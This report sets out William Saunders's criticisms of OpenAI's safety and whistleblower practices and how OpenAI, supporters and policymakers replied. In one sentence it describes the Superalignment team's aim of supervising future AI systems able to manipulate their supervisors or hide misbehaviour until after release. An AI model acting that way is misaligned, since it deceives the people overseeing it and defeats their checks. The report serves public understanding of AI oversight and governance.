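# How OpenAI, supporters and sceptics answered William Saunders's criticisms of OpenAI

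## What Saunders said about OpenAI

William Saunders is an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from 2021 to February 2024. After he resigned, he criticised the company in an open letter, in interviews and in sworn testimony to the US Senate. OpenAI's stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Saunders argued that the company was not preparing well enough for the dangers AGI would bring. Several colleagues who left around the same time made related complaints, and many of the public reactions addressed the whole group.

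Saunders worked on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. According to his profile on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, he began with techniques for using one language model to spot mistakes in another, then helped develop a method for getting a model to explain the features inside language models. Later he managed a team of four, whose work led to an open-source "transformer debugger". His group, the Alignment team, became the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He resigned from OpenAI on 15 February 2024. He later became a member of technical staff at METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, according to an undated staff page at the web address the group used when it was called ARC Evals.

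All of these were research posts. He saw his own team's situation first-hand, but he did not work in security or run product launches, which matters for some of his later statements.

Saunders explains most fully why he left in an essay on principles for the AGI race. He recalls the internal debate over OpenAI's preparedness framework, a scheme for rating how dangerous a model is in areas such as cyberattacks and help with making weapons. The first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release a system it knew to be at the top level, "Critical", meaning a possible danger to humanity as a whole. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether Saunders couldn't imagine wanting to deploy such a system. Saunders and several others pressed for a promise not to release systems rated High or Critical unless the company could first reduce the risk. OpenAI made that promise, and Saunders gives it some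 credit. He still objected that the chief executive, Sam Altman, could overrule the internal Safety Advisory Group. Saunders writes that he lost trust in the old board's ability to govern and in the leadership's good faith after the board fired Altman in November 2023 and Altman returned. His description of the framework debate comes closer than his other criticisms to an eyewitness account of a particular decision, although he does not name the executive.

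### The non-disparagement agreements

Saunders had meant to leave quietly. He writes that the papers OpenAI gave him on the way out changed his mind.

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company, even truthfully. It had used such agreements since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post about the practice. The ban lasted for life and covered any other act that might damage the company's finances or reputation. Those who signed also took on unlimited personal liability for such damage. The news site Vox drew wide attention to the agreements in May 2024. According to a passage of its report quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2024), even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms,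 could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many people, it was worth millions of dollars.

Saunders told TIME in June 2024 that he signed to keep the right to sell his equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance team, quit that April and refused to sign. He believed he was giving up millions.

Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces Altman's first response, in which he said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling it, called this embarrassing and said he had not known about it. Within days, Vox obtained company documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. According to Gizmodo's summary, Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the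 equity terms.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from future exit papers and released former employees from existing ones, except where the clause was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported the message and an apology from Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer.

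Saunders was only partly reassured. OpenAI had told him that it did not intend to enforce his agreement, but he told TIME that he might still lose access to equity worth millions for giving the interview. He and Kokotajlo pointed out that broad confidentiality agreements remained in force. In his essay, Saunders argued that under the old terms OpenAI could have fired a dissenting member of the Safety Advisory Group and then pressured that person to sign a contract forbidding any mention of the dispute to the public or the government. He also noted that OpenAI backed down only after the story was public and pressure had built inside and outside the company.

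### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 Saunders and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, usually called the Right to Warn letter. Seven gave their names: Saunders, Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, past or present employees of Google DeepMind. The six anonymous signatories were four current and two former OpenAI employees. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

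The signatories reasoned that AI companies know a great deal about the abilities and risks of their systems and have little duty to tell anyone. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stop them, and ordinary whistleblower law mainly protects people who report illegal acts. Much of what worried the signatories broke no law. They therefore asked companies to commit to four things:

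1. To stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with anyone's vested equity.
2. To set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. To let staff raise such concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
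4. Not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Under the fourth principle, staff should avoid releasing confidential material unnecessarily, and should use an adequate anonymous channel first once one exists. Until then, the signatories said, staff should remain free to take their concerns to the public. At least one OpenAI researcher publicly objected that the letter would damage trust inside the company.

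The text addresses the whole industry and makes no specific accusation against OpenAI. Saunders made his specific accusations against the company in his own name.

### Interviews in the summer of 2024

In the same week he told TIME that he had joined OpenAI hoping to find it working on large questions, such as whether a democracy could survive once machines did most of the work. He said that after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, those questions seemed to be "taking a backseat to releasing the next new shiny product". He also called Altman "very uncomfortable with oversight and accountability". Saunders inferred this from the publicly known fact that Altman sat on the bodies that might have overseen him, including the board and its safety and security committee.

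Saunders made his best-known remark in July, on the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz's podcast. He said that during his three years at the company he had sometimes asked himself whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic, and that he resigned because he did not want to work for "the Titanic of AI". The Titanic was reputed to be unsinkable but had too few lifeboats. The Apollo programme also had serious failures, but Apollo 13 had enough redundancy to bring the crew home. Windows Central's *A former OpenAI employee left* gives an example of what he meant by lifeboats: delaying the launch of a new model so that researchers have time to work out what harm it could do.

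Business Insider asked Saunders about the Apollo programme's own safety oversights, which make it an awkward model of caution. He replied by email that no one can develop a new technology with zero risk, and that he wanted OpenAI to take "all possible reasonable steps", according to Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*. The comparison conveys his judgement of OpenAI's priorities but does not identify any OpenAI launch that went wrong.

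Saunders was more specific in August with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry. He said that current AI was not all that frightening and that he was not warning about any particular product OpenAI was about to release. Marcus wrote in *Scoop* that Saunders was worried about how OpenAI or any other company would handle a future system that did pose major risks, when one chief executive could decide to release it over everyone's objections and no law would prevent it. Fortune (2024) reported that Saunders and Kokotajlo also wrote that month to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill on safety duties for developers of the largest AI models, to rebut OpenAI's arguments against the bill.

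### The Senate testimony

Saunders made his most serious claims under oath on 17 September 2024, before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) is his prepared statement, about two pages long, with the Right to Warn letter as an appendix. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) contains the spoken version and his answers to the senators, where he gave most of the explanation.

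Saunders testified that OpenAI had not made internal security a priority. He said that for "long periods of time", vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. In the spoken version he said "employees", a wider group, instead of "engineers". He included himself among those who could have done it, so he seems to have had first-hand knowledge of at least his own access. He presumably inferred the figure of hundreds from how many colleagues had similar access. He gave no dates, did not describe the vulnerabilities, and did not say whether he had reported them or whether OpenAI had since fixed them. He did not allege any theft. Asked about incentives, he attributed the problem to OpenAI's desire to maintain "research velocity" and its reluctance to adopt secure systems that would make extra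 work for researchers.

Saunders credited OpenAI with pioneering some of the tests for dangerous abilities in models, but said it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". In Hendrix's transcript, he says the company picks a release date and starts promising it to customers, and the amount of safety work then depends on the time left and on office politics. He spoke as someone who had watched this happen, but did not say what part, if any, he had played in testing before a launch. He also did not name any of the cases he meant by "repeatedly".

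Another witness, Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board until the November 2023 crisis, did name launches. She cited public reports that Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a joint safety board. She also mentioned concerns from inside OpenAI about safety commitments leading up to the launch of its GPT-4o voice assistant. Nothing Saunders said shows that he had the same launches in mind.

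From past practice Saunders moved to a prediction, that there was "a real risk" OpenAI would miss important dangerous abilities in future systems.

To show why testing mattered, Saunders pointed to o1, a model OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. He called it the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He had left OpenAI seven months earlier, so this claim cannot come from his own work there, and he cited no source for it. The claim is limited to experts, known threats and the planning stage. Later in the hearing, he described the "high risk" level of OpenAI's preparedness framework as covering systems that could start to help novices make biological weapons, but he did not say that o1 had reached that level.

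The Superalignment team's task was to find ways of supervising systems clever enough to manipulate their supervisors or to hide misbehaviour until after release. Saunders, who had worked on the team, said that its members "had to figure it out as we went along". He added that the team no longer existed and that its leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". He may have seen some of this himself, since Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, was his manager for much of his time at OpenAI. But Leike resigned in May 2024, three months after Saunders did, so Saunders had to rely on what his former colleagues said about the reasons for the later departures. He did not specify which resources were lacking, how much the team had asked for or who had refused.

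Saunders told the senators that "OpenAI will say that they are improving," but that he and other employees who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time. That forecast depends on how much time there is. In his written testimony, he thought it plausible that someone could build AGI in as little as three years. At the end of the hearing, he put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years, or by about September 2027, at 10% or more, but added that it would probably take longer. He did not explain the number beyond saying that many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms.

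He said the incentive to put speed first applied to the entire industry, so he did not present these failings as unique to OpenAI. He asked Congress for legal protection and a clear government contact for whistleblowers, outside testing of AI systems before and after release with the results shared, and an independent oversight body. He told the subcommittee that the whistleblower protections should cover risks to society even where no one has broken a law.

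## How OpenAI and its staff replied

OpenAI answered the Right to Warn letter on the day it came out, 4 June 2024. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of building capable and safe AI systems, believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk" and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Android Authority's *AI insiders call for for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024) printed the statement and further remarks, in which OpenAI said it had a history of holding technology back until the necessary safeguards were in place and that it supported government regulation. OpenAI responded to the 13 signatories as a group and did not mention Saunders.

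The spokesperson pointed to two places where staff could raise concerns: an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new Safety and Security Committee, led by board members and safety leaders. OpenAI opened the hotline in April 2024, according to a later post by OpenAI (2026), and created the committee in May. Both predated the letter, so neither was a concession to the signatories, who wanted a channel that also reached people outside the company. The company openly disagreed with them about public disclosure, saying that debate must not put the security of its technology at risk and that "bad actors" could exploit what staff revealed.

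OpenAI had already made some concessions two weeks earlier. On 21 May, in a list of ten safety practices, OpenAI (2024) wrote that as it moved towards its next leading model, it would need more time for safety testing before major launches and stronger security, eventually enough to withstand sophisticated attacks by states. Saunders later criticised the company on both points. OpenAI also described its decision-making much as he did: the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, its leadership decides and the board oversees.

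On 5 June 2024, the day after the letter, OpenAI published *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, in which its security staff explain how they protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief could use these to run a copy of the model. More than one person has to approve access to the storage that holds sensitive weights, and the permission lapses after a set time. The research network blocks outgoing traffic except to approved destinations. OpenAI had also hired an outside firm to try to break in.

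OpenAI's description of its defences is relevant to Saunders's later testimony that insiders could have stolen GPT-4, but does not contradict it. OpenAI described the defences as they stood almost four months after he left, and did not say when it had introduced each one. A list of controls also cannot show that nobody could get round them. The results of the break-in tests might have helped, but OpenAI did not include them.

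### The dispute over the fourth principle

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, gave the signatories a much fuller answer than the company did. He spoke for himself and addressed the whole group. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his posts at length in *OpenAI #8*.

Achiam accepted that fields with serious risks usually end up with some kind of whistleblower protection. He objected to the letter's fourth principle, on publishing confidential information as a last resort. He argued that confidential information from a leading AI company could itself be dangerous, and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to release it on their own judgement. He thought the signatories should have asked only for the freedom to discuss risks without using confidential material.

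He also feared that safety staff would lose standing. He wrote that AI companies had long let employees voice fears of AI catastrophe in public, on the single condition that they did not disclose confidential information. If safety staff reserved the right to break that condition, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, because nobody wants a colleague there who may derail a launch or attack it afterwards.

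Saunders gave his own reading of the letter in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He wanted staff to be free to voice opinions, discuss public facts, and speak publicly about internal matters that bear on a risk, as long as they leave out trade secrets. He thought concerns that involve trade secrets should go through the anonymous channel, with the fourth principle as the fallback if that channel fails.

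Saunders said an employee would be using the principle well if she reported a concern anonymously, heard nothing within the 30 days that company policy allowed for a response, and then talked to a reporter, revealing as little as she could. He said it would be a bad use to ignore a working channel and post a rant on Twitter that included intellectual property.

The fourth principle is much narrower than "carte blanche" where a company has a good channel, but Achiam's description fits better where there is none, because the letter would then let staff go straight to the public. Another problem is that employees would, in practice, be the first to judge whether a channel had failed, since Saunders wanted companies not to punish those who publicly claim that it has. He conceded that the principles were not precise enough to serve as laws and that anyone putting them into effect would have to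 work out more detail.

He had a better answer to Achiam's proposal that staff stick to non-confidential material. A company can define "confidential" to cover everything it has not published. If managers openly said at work that they did not care whether their system made fair decisions, an employee could not repeat this outside, even though doing so would reveal nothing about the technology. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that confidentiality agreements rule out any criticism based on what a person saw inside the company.

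Amanda Askell, who worked at the rival company Anthropic, disputed the prediction about meetings. Colleagues there had asked for her view of the ethical problems with a launch, knowing she might delay or stop it, because they did not want to release something with a serious flaw and trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that someone who raises objections can still be included in discussions. But she was describing objections made inside the company, and Achiam was at least as worried about what people might disclose outside it.

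Mowshowitz took a position between the two sides. He thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial, though he doubted that companies would build a culture of open criticism. He thought the fourth went too far, though it fell well short of "carte blanche". He did not believe any company's promise not to retaliate, and he expected the threat of leaks to do a lot of damage. He argued that in a true emergency an employee should break the rules and accept the consequences. But he thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist people who raise the alarm, and he wanted a government body that could hear confidential concerns.

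### Answers to the senators

On 22 July, Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues in the U.S. Senate (2024) sent Altman a letter with twelve questions, citing five press reports. One was the New York Times story about the Right to Warn group. The others concerned the resignations of Jan Leike and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever, a hack at OpenAI, a whistleblower complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the testing of GPT-4o. The company's answers cannot have been a response to Saunders's sworn allegations, which he did not make until September.

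Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. According to NDTV, he wrote that the company applied "rigorous safety protocols at every stage" and that employees had ways to raise concerns. He repeated that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual. The senators had also asked whether OpenAI would give up other ways of penalising critics, such as excluding them from the tender offers in which staff can sell their shares. Kwon answered that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. This did not address exclusion from tender offers or settle Saunders's worry about his own equity, since a former employee who cannot sell shares gets little benefit from keeping them.

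Kwon was more specific about computing power. When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. Kwon told the senators that the company was keeping this promise, and Altman added the next day that the 20% was for safety efforts "across the entire company". The original announcement partly supports them, since it said that many teams would contribute. But it also called the Superalignment team OpenAI's main research bet on the problem, and it referred to aligning superintelligence, which is narrower than safety work in general. Neither man said how much computing power the team had received, so their answer does not address Saunders's later testimony about the team's struggle for resources.

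OpenAI's firmest denial that summer was about GPT-4o. The Washington Post had reported in July that the company sped through safety tests to meet a May launch date, despite employees' concerns. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, replied, "We didn't cut corners on our safety process," but conceded that the launch had been stressful for staff. But another OpenAI representative had told the Post that the company "squeezed" the testing into a week, according to a later Post story carried by the Press Herald (2024). Both statements can be true if OpenAI ran every planned test quickly. In that case, the disagreement is over whether a week was enough. Kwon told the senators that more than 100 outside experts had helped to assess the model's risks, but that number does not show how much time they had.

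### The exchange over SB 1047

In August the argument turned to a California bill, SB 1047, and became more direct. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to publish a safety and security protocol, and would have protected employees who warned the state's attorney general of grave risks. On 21 August Kwon wrote to its author, Senator Scott Wiener, opposing the bill.

In OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Kwon supports the aim of developing and releasing advanced AI safely but argues that the federal government should set the rules. He writes that dangers such as biological and nuclear weapons are matters of national security, and that federal agencies have the expertise to deal with them. States that tried to build their own expertise would compete for the same few specialists. He also argues that differing state laws would slow innovation, weaken the United States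 against China and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He lists federal efforts that OpenAI backed, including voluntary commitments to the White House and three bills in Congress. He thinks states should keep to narrower problems, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

Saunders and Kokotajlo answered the next day. Fortune described their letter as going to the bill's sponsor, but they addressed it to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), they say they are "disappointed but not surprised" by OpenAI's lobbying, and they take on Kwon's arguments one at a time:

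- **Federal action:** Existing efforts did not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. Congress had shown no willingness to pass meaningful rules, and if it ever did, federal law could override California's.
- **Companies leaving:** The bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, so moving away would not help. OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act, and no exodus followed.
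- **The burden on developers:** OpenAI had already promised voluntarily to do most of what the bill required. The main difference was that the state could hold it to those promises.

They also contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had asked for changes to the bill and then judged it probably beneficial on balance.

The two men backed this up with more specific charges than Saunders later made to the Senate. They wrote that GPT-4 had been released early in India "in direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures". They also wrote that OpenAI had claimed strict internal controls despite a major security breach, and had fired a colleague partly for raising concerns about security. They linked to press reports for these charges and offered no first-hand evidence. The letter shows that Saunders already knew of the India release that Helen Toner raised at the Senate hearing a month later.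 It may well have been one of the launches he had in mind in his testimony.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the company strongly disagreed with the "mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047". Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill* quotes the reply alongside Kwon's argument for federal rules, but does not identify any sentence that OpenAI considered false. The company had some grounds for complaint, because Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that Altman called for regulation and then opposed it "when actual regulation is on the table", while Kwon had opposed only state regulation of this kind. But as Kwon described them, none of the three federal bills he listed placed safety duties on developers. One supported the new US AI Safety Institute, another widened access to research computing and the third funded education. OpenAI has since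 called for mandatory national rules with independent assessment.

### The safety committee and the Senate testimony

OpenAI made its largest change to oversight on 16 September 2024, the day before Saunders testified. It announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman left the committee, which until then could only make recommendations.

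OpenAI did not mention Saunders. The hearing had been public knowledge for at least three days, but an announcement was due around then anyway, because in May OpenAI had given the committee 90 days to review the company's practices and had promised to publish the outcome. The timing is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was responding to the hearing.

The change met one of Saunders's complaints, that Altman sat on the bodies that might have overseen him. It did not create the oversight organisation outside the company that Saunders asked Congress for the next day. OpenAI also said it was working to hire more security staff and to divide up internal information further, which normally means each employee has access to less of it. These measures would reduce the kind of insider risk Saunders described, but the company did not say whether such a risk had existed.

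No direct reply from OpenAI to Saunders's Senate testimony has been found. The table lists his main claims alongside the company's most closely related statements, nearly all of which it made before he testified.

| Saunders's claim | OpenAI's nearest statement or action | Kind of reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of engineers could have stolen its best models | Described its access controls (June 2024) | General assurance |
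| | Planned to divide up internal information further (September 2024) | Change of process |
| Launches took priority over rigorous testing | Said it cut no corners on GPT-4o (July 2024) | Denial of fact, about one launch |
| | Let a board committee delay releases (September 2024) | Change of process |
| The Superalignment team struggled for resources | Said the 20% pledge covered the whole company (July and August 2024) | Denial of fact, about the pledge only |
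| Altman was uncomfortable with oversight | Removed him from the safety committee (September 2024) | Change of process |
| Exit papers silenced departing staff | Dropped the non-disparagement terms (May 2024) | Change of process |
| | Said it had never cancelled vested equity (May 2024) | Denial of fact, about cancellations only |
| OpenAI will not be ready for AGI in time | Cited its safety record and scientific approach (June 2024) | General assurance |

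OpenAI and its staff have denied only narrow points of fact. One denial concerns GPT-4o, which came out three months after Saunders resigned and which he never named. Another concerns cancelling people's equity, but Saunders objected to the threat and did not accuse OpenAI of carrying it out. Neither OpenAI nor its staff have confirmed or denied his most serious factual claim, that the company's models could be stolen. Their silence is weak evidence either way, because a company has good reasons not to discuss old security holes in public.

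OpenAI was sharper with former employees who opposed its plan to restructure. In April 2025 more than 30 people, including nine former employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the company under the control of its nonprofit parent. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) lists Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton among the former employees, but not Saunders. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the nonprofit would grow stronger and that the new for-profit would resemble Anthropic's, "where some of these former employees now work". The group responded that none of its former OpenAI signatories worked at Anthropic.

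### New rules for raising concerns

The signatories' demand for a safe way to report problems took longer to have an effect. In October 2024 OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its internal policy on raising concerns. In that version, OpenAI (2024) banned retaliation against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, and barred staff from trying to identify anonymous callers to the hotline. It promised to investigate alleged misconduct, meaning breaches of law or company rules, but concerns about strategic priorities or product launches went to the teams responsible for them. Much of what Saunders complained about fell into the latter group, so his concerns could have gone back to the people whose decisions he was questioning.

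OpenAI (2026) rewrote the policy in January 2026 and created a separate route for AI safety concerns. Employees can now report gaps in testing or in the launch process without alleging that someone broke a rule. The compliance team reviews the concern with experts and may pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. Staff may also go to regulators or Congress at any time without telling the company.

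The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that had sent OpenAI criticisms of the earlier policy, called the new one the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) counts 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations as at least partly met, and reports that OpenAI said the revision was already under way when the criticisms arrived. But AIWI could not tell how independent the compliance team was from executives, and it found no way for an employee to appeal or to take a concern directly to the board's safety committee. OpenAI aims to update people who report misconduct within 30 days, but sets no time limit for reviewing a safety concern.

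OpenAI has not accepted the fourth principle. It still forbids revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects, and its policy lists unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct. An appendix for staff in the European Union describes protections closer to what the signatories wanted. EU law may protect a person who goes public after reporting a breach of EU law and seeing no appropriate action within a legal time limit, or who reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger.

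## Who supported Saunders, and how his claims were used in policy debates

Saunders had many supporters, but few of them could know whether his account of OpenAI was true. Most backed his proposals for whistleblower protection, outside testing and independent oversight. Others quoted him in campaigns that had their own aims. Much of the support went to the 13 signatories of the Right to Warn letter as a group, months before he testified.

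### The letter's backers

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter in June 2024, backing its four principles for the whole industry. Their endorsement is not evidence for Saunders's claim, made to the Senate three months later, that engineers could have stolen GPT-4. Russell went a little further than the other two. He called the letter "quite brave and effective" in a remark to the trade magazine The Drum, reproduced in AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, and said OpenAI could not go on telling governments to trust its expertise. He was commenting on whom governments should trust and did not vouch for any particular event.

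Signing the letter also didn't necessarily mean criticising OpenAI, since people could sign it because they wanted the protections it called for. The letter lists no time at OpenAI for two of the named signatories, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda.

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, gave the group free legal help. He approached Kokotajlo after Vox reported on the exit agreements, and Kokotajlo passed his name on to others who felt the same way. About a week after the letter came out, Lessig was representing 15 former OpenAI employees, according to Gazetteer SF's *Lawrence Lessig … says OpenAI whistleblowers are examining ‘every legal option’*.

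Lessig argued that California law treats vested options as wages, which an employer cannot withhold until a departing worker promises to keep quiet. If he was right, OpenAI could not legally take the equity of someone like Kokotajlo, who refused to sign. The argument helped Saunders less, because he had signed and Lessig made an exception for people who agree to new restrictions when they leave. Lessig told Gazetteer SF that his clients still worried about being sued, and that he was considering both a lawsuit and legislation.

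Larry Lessig also argued publicly for a right to warn, including on the podcast *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (Frazier, Lessig and Patja, 2024), and compared it to having fire alarms in schools. TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a 'Right To Warn' About Looming Trouble* called such rules sensible. It attributed the departures from OpenAI to staff who feared the company would overlook future dangers, and dismissed the theory that they had seen a secret, unsafe breakthrough. Saunders gave much the same account of his own worries that summer.

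### Why the senators trusted insiders

At the September hearing, the two senators who led the subcommittee explained why they would listen to former employees over executives. Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, said the executives who had made optimistic predictions to the subcommittee all seemed to have "a very significant financial interest" in what they were saying. The witnesses had seen the technology from the inside and had less reason to promote it.

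Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, said Altman had once assured him in his office that there would be safeguards and teams testing for dangers, but that companies were now cutting corners in a rush to market. He said he had learned "don't trust big tech" from social media companies, which had also asked for trust for years.

Hawley's argument is somewhat persuasive in Saunders's case, because Saunders feared losing access to his equity and so had a financial reason to stay quiet. AIWI now lists him as working at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, which a sceptic could take as a motive, but there is no sign that he worked there when he testified. Even without a financial motive, Saunders could still be wrong about things he did not see.

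Hawley then read Helen Toner, the former board member, assurances that Altman had given the subcommittee in 2023, and asked whether they were accurate in her experience. Altman had said that OpenAI built safety into its systems "at all levels", and that before releasing any system it tested it extensively, brought in outside experts and set up monitoring. Toner replied that one could accurately describe the company's activities that way. She said the question was "how much is enough", who decides, and what incentives they have.

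By this account, Altman's assurances and Saunders's criticism could both be true. Toner asked whether a safety team helps to shape a product from the start or receives it a couple of weeks before the launch deadline. Her question is close to Saunders's description of OpenAI setting release dates first and fitting in safety work afterwards, but she said she was not referring to any specific incident at the company.

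When Hawley pressed her on whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said it depended on how fast the company's research progressed, which Saunders's forecast also depends on. She had "serious concerns" if OpenAI's most aggressive predictions were right, and was somewhat less worried if they were wrong.

Saunders's view of security got some support from the resignation statement of his former manager, Jan Leike, which Blumenthal read out at the hearing. Leike wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring and preparing for the next generation of models. His complaint was about priorities, and the passage Blumenthal read did not mention weak access controls.

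Hendrix's transcript shows that Blumenthal was the only senator who questioned Saunders. He asked five questions, which other witnesses could also answer: whether Saunders agreed with Leike, how to protect whistleblowers, whether companies reward safety work, whether regulation would hold back innovation, and when AI would be as smart as people. The senators praised the insiders' firsthand knowledge, but nobody asked Saunders about the security holes, his most serious factual claim.

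Saunders returned to the risk of theft when Blumenthal raised innovation and competition with China. He said that if a foreign government stole an advanced system before its makers understood the dangers, the two countries could end up in a standoff, each afraid that the other would use it. He thought the United States could not hold a lead without being very careful about security. He also warned that a large AI disaster could turn people against the industry, as Chernobyl had turned them against nuclear power.

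### Support for his remedies

In the same answer, Saunders explained how regulation might avoid burdening harmless systems. Developers would test for dangerous abilities, and extra requirements would apply only once a system reached a set level. Companies were starting to adopt such frameworks voluntarily, but no law enforced them. He wanted the rules settled early, because a company that had put billions of dollars into a system would find it hard to hold it back over unresolved safety concerns. His written testimony also backed a framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had drafted, with an independent oversight body and compulsory transparency.

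The other witnesses agreed with much of this, though they worried about different harms. In *Some cheerful notes on the US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI*, Olle Häggström (2024) was encouraged by this agreement. He placed Toner and Saunders on the AI safety side, which focuses on the risk of losing control of very capable systems. He placed Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris closer to AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as bias and deepfakes. The two camps often accuse each other of working on the wrong problems, but all four witnesses supported regulation and whistleblower protection.

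Häggström quoted Saunders's estimate of the chance of catastrophe and wrote that it was "nothing new" to him, though he was glad to hear it put clearly in the Senate. His post shows agreement between people who already feared an AI catastrophe, and it does not discuss the access-control claim.

A clearer example of others using Saunders's words is *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy by a writer who attended the hearing. Its "key takeaway" is that regulation must prioritise outside testing before and after release, with the results shared. The passage, including its praise for the senators' framework, follows Saunders's written testimony almost word for word but does not credit him. The writer, who had previously worked on whistleblower protection, added that such protection matters most where regulation lags behind an industry.

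Twelve days after the hearing, the New York Times published *Laws Need to Catch Up to Artificial Intelligence’s Unique Risks* (Lovely, 2024). In it, the journalist Garrison Lovely proposed a narrow federal law that would let employees tell Congress about a model they reasonably believed to be a significant safety risk. A special inspector general would receive their reports, and companies would have to tell staff about the channel. Saunders had asked for much the same protection and point of contact. But Lovely does not mention him, and the letter's signatories had been making the argument since June, so there is no reason to trace the proposal to his testimony.

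### The whistleblower bills

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with support from both parties. As AIWI describes it, the bill would:

- stop companies from using confidentiality agreements to silence staff about AI risks;
- protect good-faith reports of, among other things, security vulnerabilities;
- let whistleblowers sue in federal court even if they had agreed to private arbitration;
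- provide remedies that include double back pay.

An employee who reported the kind of weakness Saunders described would probably have protection under it.

However, no documented link connects the bill to Saunders's testimony. Grassley had written to Altman about OpenAI's confidentiality agreements on 1 August 2024, almost seven weeks before Saunders testified. The legal research group LawAI traces the bill to the controversy over OpenAI's exit papers, and quotes the Right to Warn letter on the gap in existing law. Saunders contributed to that pressure as one of the letter's 13 signatories.

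Congress has not passed it. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (August 2026), Sayidali, Ganz and Koch were still urging lawmakers to expand the proposals before them. They opened with Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, then discussed the group letter.

California acted sooner. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 53 in September 2025. It protects employees who reasonably believe there is a danger, even if they turn out to be wrong. In retaliation cases, it also shifts the burden of proof towards the employer and lets a court order the employer to stop retaliating. The law built on a report by experts whom Newsom had convened, which refers to the Right to Warn group, whose open letter Saunders had signed. Saunders had also campaigned for SB 1047, but there is no evidence that SB 53 drew on what he told the Senate.

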